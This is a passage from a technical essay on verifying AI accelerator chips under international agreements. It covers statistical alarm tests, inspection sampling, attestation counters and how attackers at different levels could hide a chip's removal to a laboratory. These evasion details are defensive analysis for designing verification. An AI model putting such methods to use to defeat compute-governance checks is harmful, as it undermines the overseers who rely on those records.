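Fleet data can also correct mistaken intuitions. A chip that reports normal power and temperature and then suddenly goes silent may have failed rather than been removed. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, examined incidents at a German computing center in which servers lost contact with a GPU. In the five with complete records, the readings gave little or no warning before they disappeared. Sudden silence is therefore normal for this fault, and its likelihood ratio as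 evidence of removal may be close to 1. Similarly, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, traced 62 illegal memory accesses, a common GPU error, and found that mistakes in users' code caused 41 and faults in the hardware or system software caused 21.

### Small deviations that add up

Some tampering might shift a reading only slightly, so that no single report looks unusual. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations:

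Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the deviation on day n, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h.

Suppose that an idle chip normally answers a timed challenge in 1,000 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds from day to day. The overseer sets k at 5 and h at 40. From day 3, a small hidden workload slows the answers by about 10 milliseconds:

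| Day | Deviation (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 | 21 |
| 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 8 | 12 | 38 |
| 9 | 10 | 43 |

The alarm comes on day 9, although no answer was more than 15 milliseconds late. With this limit, however, an untampered chip would cause a false alarm about once every 340 days, which comes to about 300 a day across 100,000 chips. Raising h to about 74 reduces the rate to one in 10,000 chip-days. The test would then take about 15 days on average to notice a 10-millisecond slowdown. A test that looked at each answer separately would need about 300 days at the same false-alarm rate. (These figures assume that the daily deviations are independent and follow a normal distribution.)

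The test also accumulates changes with innocent causes. During the Llama 3 training run, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. A similar slowdown in the example would be 10 to 20 milliseconds, as large as the effect of the hidden workload. The overseer could compare each chip with others in the same room, or adjust the expected value for the season. But if the expected value adapts too easily, an attacker can avoid detection by increasing the hidden workload slowly enough.

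### One chip or a whole site

An alarm from one chip and a rise in alarms across a site require different investigations. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that diagnoses faulty machines partly from their wiring. If several connected GPUs show similar symptoms, the likely cause is a component they share. Likewise, if 200 chips on one switch miss the same report, the overseer has one event to explain rather than 200 separate ones.

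A shared cause can affect an entire fleet for weeks. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that repair rates rose twice while a large data-center company was introducing its own network card, once because of a start-up problem and once because of an incompatibility with rack switches. Each problem took six to ten weeks to find and fix. Excluding these episodes, 0.2 to 0.9 cards failed per 1,000 servers a month.

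A site can also have unusually many alarms even if none of its chips does. At the rate assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 chips should have about 30 false alarms a month. If the alarms were independent, the chance of 60 or more would be about one in a million. The next step is to compare the site with others that use the same chips, drivers and cooling. If they also have twice the usual number, the cause is probably the hardware or a software release. If they don't, the cause is local, but it could still be a hot room or a bad batch of boards rather than tampering.

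All the chips at a site also share an operator. If an operator alters every machine in one night, the alarms will resemble those from a routine update. An overseer can check whether the manufacturer published a release around that date and whether its published measurements match the new reports. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes error reports that a user can filter by site and machine type, which would help with such comparisons if the overseer could verify the owner's site labels.

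### What to do after an alarm

With ten false alarms a day, the overseer should start with cheap responses and move to expensive ones only if the anomaly remains.

The easiest check after a failed attestation is to repeat the challenge with a new nonce, which takes seconds and can resolve a failure caused by a lost message or a temporary network fault. The verifier should do this immediately, before the host can restore a clean state, and keep the first report in case the failure recurs.

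Many faults unrelated to tampering also disappear without a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance figures in which restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent.

The overseer can next require a full power cycle, which restarts the chip's measurements from scratch and clears settings that may survive a reboot. Such leftover settings are a possible cause of the index 9 mismatch. A power cycle may also erase evidence, so the verifier should first collect whatever signed counters and logs the chip can provide.

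A power cycle can waste a lot of the operator's computing time. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a training job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes to recover when one server drops out, because all the chips must work in step. One power cycle could therefore waste almost 17,000 GPU-hours, and ten a day could waste about 7 percent of the cluster's time. Their system reduces each stall to 3 minutes by letting most of the cluster continue. The overseer could also wait for a planned interruption, such as the firmware and operating-system upgrades that stopped Llama 3 training at least once a day. But an operator who knows when the power cycle will happen can prepare for it.

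If the anomaly remains, or the operator blames a repair, the overseer can ask for repair records. Wen and colleagues describe the records a real repair should leave. Monitoring takes the machine offline, and a set of tests runs for many hours. If the machine fails, the system identifies a suspect part, a technician makes a repair, and the tests run again. This repeats until the machine passes or the case goes to an expert. A genuine record should contain failed tests, the action taken and a final pass, with times that fit the gap in the chip's reports.

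A repair without a broken part is not suspicious in itself. Technicians often just remove a component and plug it back in. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that this solved 63.2 percent of cases involving the network card.

The most expensive response is a physical inspection. An inspector can check that the chip is present, look for added wires or damaged seals, and send the board to a laboratory. Few alarms would justify opening the chip package, because that would probably destroy the chip.

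### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can also choose chips at random, without waiting for an alarm. If a share f of the chips is altered, the chance that n random inspections include at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips in a fleet have been tampered with, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The size of the fleet hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 inspections are about as informative for a million chips as for 10,000.

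This assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize only a share d, then d × f replaces f:

| Altered chips that inspectors recognize | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |

An attacker who leaves no physical trace brings d to zero, and then no number of inspections will help.

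A sample can also be clean even when many chips in the fleet have been altered. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been altered, 300 perfect inspections would have a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. If only 10 have been altered, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Alarms can make inspection much more efficient. In the earlier example, a randomly chosen chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being altered, and one that has caused an alarm has a 1 in 400 chance. Inspecting a chip that has caused an alarm is therefore 25 times as likely to find an altered one. But inspecting only those chips would miss every altered chip that causes no alarm, so an overseer should also inspect some chips at random.

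The overseer has to choose the random sample and keep it secret until the inspectors arrive. Each chosen chip should sign a fresh report before anyone removes it, so that the operator can't substitute a clean board. Even then, the inspectors need to confirm that the report came from the board in front of them, for instance by disconnecting the board and checking that its reports stop.

### When a false accusation is costly

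The right threshold depends on the response. Let C be the harm from acting against an innocent operator, and B the benefit of acting against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of tampering exceeds

C / (B + C)

Repeating a challenge takes almost no effort, so even a 1 in 400 chance of tampering justifies it. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the overseer should be at least 99 percent sure before making an accusation. Reaching that level from odds of 1 to 400 requires further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 40,000. An unauthorized circuit found on the board might provide this, but signals from an ordinary report seldom will, because the failure rates and the links between signals are too uncertain.

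Automatic penalties need particular caution. Petrie and Aarne specify that false positives in tamper detection should be rare, to avoid disrupting AI developers. When detection is used only for verification, a false positive might just mean an unnecessary visit, but some of their designs would permanently disable a chip that detected tampering. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, a fleet of 100,000 such chips would lose about 3,600 working accelerators in the first year.

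Overseers also have limited staff. Bidollahkhani and colleagues compare detection methods under a fixed alert budget, which lets each method flag the same share of readings, such as 1 percent. With 100,000 reports a day, 1 percent would be 1,000 alarms. An overseer who could investigate only five a day would have to flag just one report in 20,000 and would miss more tampering. That budget would produce five alarms a day even if nobody were tampering, so the number of alarms isn't evidence against an operator.

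Rival states that make an agreement should settle the procedure for handling alarms before the first one occurs. An operator who doesn't know the rules can reasonably call an accusation arbitrary, but publishing the exact thresholds would let an attacker try to stay below them. One compromise is to publish the possible responses and the evidence each requires, but keep secret when challenges will occur and which chips will be inspected. Until an inspection or equally strong evidence settles the matter, the overseer should record an anomaly as unexplained and give the operator the raw report so that its engineers can look for a fault.

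## Which signals are hard to keep consistent

Physical tampering usually takes a chip out of service for a while, and the absence affects many records at once. An attacker who alters one record to hide the absence has to make the others match, including records that someone else keeps.

*DARPA* (2016), by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, uses a device's absence to detect attacks on networks of small devices. Attacks that open a chip's package take from several hours to weeks. Some let the attacker probe the chip while it runs, but the chip must still be off while the attacker removes the packaging and the layers beneath it. The survey *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) cites seven works that also assume a physical attack takes the device offline. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude attacks that only measure a running chip from outside, which can take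 just a few minutes.

### A chip that is away for 30 hours

Suppose an operator disconnects one GPU from an eight-GPU server at 10:00 on Monday, takes it to a laboratory, and returns it at 16:00 on Tuesday. In the laboratory, the chip starts 40 times, has power for six hours in total, and signs three reports for the laboratory's own use. The verifier requests a report about once an hour, at irregular times.

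The chip in this example signs more than NVIDIA's claims list contains. Each report includes a report number, the number of boots, the uptime since the last boot, and the total time the chip has ever been powered. All the values are invented.

| Record | Who keeps it | Monday, 10:00 | Tuesday, 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | The chip | 14 | 55 |
| Uptime | The chip | 500 hours | A few minutes |
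| Total powered-on time | The chip | 4,000 hours | 4,006 hours |
| Report number | The chip | 812 | 816 |
| Firmware hashes and debug status | The chip | As expected | As expected |
| Power and temperature | The host | Normal | 30 hours blank, or invented |
| Boots of the other seven GPUs | Those GPUs | 20 each | 22 each |
| Requests for reports | The verifier | Answered | About 30 unanswered |
| Site's power use | The overseer's meter | 1,000 kW | 999.3 kW during the absence |

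The hashes stay the same because the laboratory studied the chip without changing its firmware. The other seven GPUs each gain two boots because technicians would normally switch off the server once to remove a GPU and again to put it back.

The site's power meter is almost useless for detecting the absence of a single GPU. A GPU drawing 700 watts accounts for 0.07 percent of the site's load, so ordinary variation would hide its absence. A meter on the server itself would show the drop in power clearly.

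### Relations between the records

Let T be the real time between two reports, and P the increase in the chip's powered-on time. Apart from small clock errors:

- P cannot be negative or greater than T.
- If the chip has not booted, its uptime must have risen by P.
- If it has booted, its new uptime cannot exceed P.

In the example, T is 30 hours and P is 6, so the true record satisfies all three. But it doesn't fit the excuse of a power failure, which should have added one boot and no powered-on time, or of a network failure, which should have added 30 powered-on hours and no boots.

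Suppose the operator blames the network and manages to change only the boot count, from 55 back to 14. The report then shows the uptime falling from 500 hours to a few minutes without a boot, which is impossible. Changing the uptime to 530 hours fixes that but requires P to be 30 hours, not 6. Changing P as well leaves a report number that is three too high. Changing all four values still doesn't explain why the other seven GPUs answered requests during the supposed network failure, or why each has two new boots.

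The server's TPM already signs several of these values together. The tpm2-tools manual page for tpm2_gettime shows uptime, powered-on time and the reset and restart counts in a single signed structure, so the host cannot combine today's uptime with yesterday's reset count. In the TPM code in Android's source repository, uptime returns to zero when the TPM gets power. A full start then raises the reset count, while waking from sleep raises only the restart count. A drop in uptime must therefore come with an increase in at least one of the two counts.

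Someone could try to erase this history by clearing the TPM. According to tpm2-tools, the powered-on time and the reset count run from the last clear, but the uptime runs from the last start. A TPM with 500 hours of uptime and only two hours of powered-on time has therefore probably been cleared within the past two hours. An honest company could give notice before clearing a TPM.

Changing the firmware version normally requires a boot too. Caliptra is an exception because it can update its firmware while running, so the verifier has to look for the update in the chip's cumulative hash instead. But CHIPS Alliance specifies that Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image at a cold boot, keeps it until the next one, and includes a hash of it in a certificate. If the owner key changed without a cold boot, the reports would conflict even if every firmware signature were valid.

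Reported work also has to fit the time available. Suppose the GPU is a B200, which can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator's job log shows it training at 40 percent of that speed throughout the 30 hours, for a total of 9.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. With power for only six hours, the chip could have performed at most 4.9 × 10¹⁹, even at full speed. Either the job log is false or another GPU did the work. The energy limit is looser because energy per operation varies widely.

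Finally, the counters before and after a gap must fit the explanation for it. This check must allow for how counters behave when power fails. To limit wear on its permanent memory, a TPM may keep a frequently used counter in working memory and save it only occasionally. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) requires such a counter to jump ahead after a sudden loss of power, so that it never repeats a value. In the specification's example, written here in decimal, a saved value of 95,137 becomes 98,303.

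This jump of 3,166 has an innocent cause, but an attacker could use such a jump to hide reports. If the chip had signed 1,000 undisclosed reports before the power failed, the counter would have restarted at the same value, as long as it had not passed its next saving point. A verifier should therefore give report numbers less weight across a sudden power loss, or the designer should have the chip save every increment.

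### Signals against attackers

The table assumes that the chip signs all its own values and keeps its counters inside its package. "Only by silence" means that the attacker can withhold the report but not make it look normal. The last column assumes that the key holder also controls the host, because otherwise the real chip's reports could still reach the verifier and conflict with the forged ones. An asterisk marks a contested entry.

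| Signal | Host-level attacker | Board-level attacker | Root-of-trust attacker | Key holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched firmware hash | Only by silence | Can suppress* | Can suppress | Can suppress |
| Outdated firmware version | Only by silence* | Can suppress* | Can suppress | Can suppress* |
| Open debug port | Only by silence | Can suppress* | Can suppress | Can suppress |
| Skipped report number | Only by silence | Only by silence | Can suppress | Can suppress |
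| Extra boots or missing powered-on time | Only by silence | Can suppress* | Can suppress | Can suppress |
| Signed power readings | Only by silence | Can suppress | Can suppress | Can suppress |
| Host-reported power readings | Can suppress | Can suppress | Cannot alone | Can suppress |
| Unanswered requests | Cannot alone | Cannot alone | Cannot alone* | Can suppress |
| Other chips' signed records | Only by silence | Only by silence | Cannot alone | Only by silence |
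| Late answer to a timed calculation | Cannot alone | Cannot alone | Cannot alone | Cannot alone |
| The overseer's meter or inspection | Cannot alone | Cannot alone | Cannot alone | Cannot alone |

The board-level entries are the most doubtful. To hide altered firmware, an attacker would have to make the chip sign a false measurement. Researchers have done this with a genuine Intel processor, but that does not establish that it is possible on an H100. An attacker can avoid raising the boot count only if the hardware counts boots too late or the root of trust stays powered. Advancing the report number is harder to avoid because the chip does it as part of signing.

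A host-level attacker normally can't overstate a firmware version. AMD's Milan processors are an exception, because researchers extracted the secret behind their signing keys using software alone. On designs that tie keys to firmware versions, an attacker with a stolen key can claim only the versions that key covers.

A root-of-trust attacker might avoid leaving requests unanswered if someone at the data center forwards them to the laboratory over a network. This works only while the chip has power, and a time limit on answers could reveal the extra distance.

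A key holder can sign any content, so only outside facts and the verifier's own history still constrain it.

### What each attacker could remove

The laboratory work required more than access to the host, but an operator might try to hide it with host access alone. The table gives the result for each attacker. The key holder already had a copy of the key on Monday.

| Attacker | Conflicts it could remove | Conflicts that would remain |
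|---|---|---|
| Host-level | Blank telemetry and false job logs | 41 extra boots, 6 hours of powered-on time, three missing reports, about 30 unanswered requests |
| Board-level | Possibly the extra boots and the missing powered-on time | The unanswered requests and the other GPUs' boots |
| Root-of-trust | Every conflict in the chip's own values | The unanswered requests and the other GPUs' boots |
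| Key holder | The chip's own values and the unanswered requests | The other GPUs' boots, an empty place in the server, and any timed calculation that needs the missing GPU |

The board-level attacker could try to make the trip look like a network failure by keeping the root of trust powered throughout. The report would then show 30 hours of powered-on time and no extra boots. This would not work if the laboratory opened the package, because the chip must be off during that step.

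The root-of-trust attacker gains control too late to hide the device's absence. By the time the laboratory succeeds, the verifier has already logged many unanswered requests, and later signatures can't fill those gaps. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on the same timing. Each device in their network regularly broadcasts a signed, timestamped message called a heartbeat, which the other devices log. An attacker may eventually extract a device's key and forge the missing heartbeats, but by then at least one untouched device has recorded the absence.

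The heartbeat method still works if an attacker captures every device but one. It would suit a server of eight GPUs, because an operator who controls only the host cannot sign heartbeats for a missing GPU. But it assumes the attacker wants to avoid disrupting the network. An operator could disconnect all eight GPUs and report a power failure, leaving no GPU in the server with a log for that period.

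An attacker who holds the chip's key can answer every request while the chip is absent, but the chip's own report counter will be behind when it returns. If the forged reports have reached number 842, the chip's next report will still be number 816. The attacker must either keep signing in the chip's place indefinitely or also alter the chip's counters.

### Is consistency harder to fake than a single value?

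The example suggests that tampered values are hard to keep consistent, because changing one forces changes to others. But this helps only if the attacker can't make all those changes from one place. A single root of trust produces the boot count, uptime, powered-on time and report number, so they aren't independent evidence. More values from the same source would add nothing against someone who controls it. Petrie and Aarne note that several independent data sources are more robust because an attacker has to falsify all of them.

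The verifier's history is just as important. Without Monday's report, Tuesday's looks normal, since a chip may well have 55 boots and 4,006 hours of use. Anyone who could edit the stored report could hide the absence, so the operator should have no control over the verifier's database.

Third, some checks must come at times the operator can't predict. If the verifier asked for a report only on Monday mornings, the chip could make the whole trip without missing a request. If requests come at random, once a day on average, the chance that none falls within a given 30-hour period is still 29 percent. At one every four hours on average, it is about one in 1,800.

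A fixed schedule can also work if the checks are frequent enough. Ibrahim and colleagues require the interval between heartbeats to be shorter than the minimum time an attack needs, minus an allowance for network delay and clock error. If opening a chip took it offline for at least four hours, checking slightly more often than every four hours would catch every such absence. But shorter attacks could fit between scheduled checks, so random requests are a useful addition.

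#### One root of trust may sign everything

This objection is largely correct for today's accelerators. A single attestation key signs the H100's whole report, as Gu and colleagues describe. Some boards have a separate security chip from Microchip that checks firmware during start-up, but the report doesn't include a signature from that chip. If the H100's own values were the only ones checked, a root-of-trust attacker could easily keep them consistent.

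Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) show in *Proof of Cloud* how a second root of trust can help. Their system protects customers who use virtual machines on Intel processors. As a virtual machine starts, Intel's attestation and a TPM certified by the cloud company record overlapping measurements of the same firmware and operating system. The verifier requires the two signed reports to match, which prevents an attacker from combining genuine reports from different machines. They built the system on Google Cloud and proved that it resists such attacks even if the host's software is malicious.

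The method depends on trusting the cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the company is disinterested and would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. A customer can reasonably assume this, but an overseer investigating the company can't, so the second root would have to belong to the overseer or to a rival state. Both roots would also need to independently record the same value for a GPU, such as when it lost power.

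#### A simulator could generate a coherent history

A program that models a GPU could generate boot, uptime, temperature and power records that agree perfectly. Once someone has written it, faking a year of consistent records takes little more effort than faking a day's. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that records are genuine when whoever might fake them controls all the sources and has a signing key.

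The simulator would still have to continue from the verifier's stored values and answer requests containing unpredictable nonces. A program with the key can do both, but it can't perform a large calculation at a GPU's speed without a GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose issuing timed calculations on a random schedule, and they expect the matrix test to be hard to offload to ordinary processors, smaller GPUs or distant cloud servers.

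The attacker could connect the simulator to an undeclared GPU of the same model, and would need one for every missing chip. Many operators have one spare GPU, but sales records might reveal 1,000. Timed calculations are therefore more useful against large-scale substitution than against a laboratory that needs a single chip.

#### The operator may call it a repair

An operator who took a GPU to a laboratory may not need to falsify anything, because a real repair could leave identical records. A technician looking for an intermittent fault could easily start a chip 40 times, run it for six hours and request three reports, and would also have to switch the server off twice.

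Consistency checks do not solve this problem, because they test whether an explanation fits the records, and this one does. The overseer needs outside evidence, such as the manufacturer's record of receiving the chip. If the chip was repaired on the operator's premises, there may be no independent record. An agreement could require the operator to give notice before removing a chip and let an inspector attend, although sudden faults would leave little time for this.

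The overseer can also treat every returned chip as new. A Caliptra chip derives an identity from its owner's random bits. CHIPS Alliance recommends that an owner who has registered this identity accept a different one only after registering the chip again.

The owner would need to add new bits after the repair, because the laboratory may have read the existing ones. Caliptra has only two slots for them, and each can be used once, so an owner who fills one slot on delivery can renew the identity only once. Someone the overseer trusts would have to attend the renewal, as with the first registration.

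### Design choices and their costs

Claims that signals are hard to keep consistent are therefore strongest for records the suspect doesn't control. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than to prevent it entirely. The 30-hour case suggests several ways to make a laboratory visit leave lasting evidence.

**Separate sensors.** A power meter on each server, owned by the overseer, would detect a missing GPU that a site-wide meter would not. Petrie and Aarne also consider the server's management module, a plug-in part that already has access to information such as power use. A different manufacturer could supply the module without the motherboard having to be replaced, though its readings may be easier to falsify because it is not on the main data path.

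Detailed power readings can reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. But the overseer needs only hourly totals to detect an absence, so the meter could discard everything finer. Readings meant to distinguish training from inference would reveal far more, and the parties would have to agree on them separately. Each added meter can also fail, and its faulty readings would then conflict with an honest report.

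**Counters that hardware advances.** The chip's hardware should raise the boot count before the boot ROM makes any security decision, so that failed attacks count too. The counter's memory can wear out, and if the chip then refused to start, a minor fault could mean losing an expensive accelerator. It would be better for the chip to keep working and report that its counter had failed, so that the overseer could decide whether to replace it.

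The counters could also be spread across the chip. Ansari describes a proposal for thousands of security blocks, each with its own license check and usage limit. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no single enclosure would protect them. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites another assessment that found no working prototypes.

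**Signed telemetry.** If one signature covers the power readings, uptime, boot count and report number, the host can't attach last month's power curve to today's counters. A verifier can then also check whether the reported energy fits the time the chip had power.

Operators may fear that such signatures would amount to surveillance. When NVIDIA presented its fleet software in December 2025, it called the service optional and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The agent's code is public, and customers can write sample output to their own machines to see what it collects. Signed telemetry should be equally open, with a published format and reports that the operator can read in full. Otherwise a rival state would have good reason to suspect that the signed data contained more than the agreement allowed.

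**Keys that depend on continuity.** In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), a leader device issues a new secret each period, and each device needs the previous secret to get the next one, so a device that misses a whole period can't rejoin. A six-hour period would lock out the GPU in the example, but a one-day period would not if the GPU was present for part of both Monday and Tuesday and received each day's secret.

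However, a network fault would also lock out honest chips, and the scheme depends on a single leader. Its designers propose an extension to help it withstand outages. In a data center, the overseer would have to run the leader and be able to readmit chips after an explained outage. Each readmission would give an attacker another chance to present a laboratory visit as a fault.

**A key derived from the enclosure.** Petrie and Aarne discuss deriving a chip's signing key from tiny physical differences in its enclosure, such as those in a conductive mesh inside the wall. Opening the enclosure would change the measurements, and the chip could no longer sign with its original key. Invasive laboratory work would therefore have a lasting effect that didn't depend on a counter. A legitimate repair inside the enclosure would have the same effect, and damage during transport might too, so the manufacturer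 would need a supervised way to give a repaired chip a new identity.
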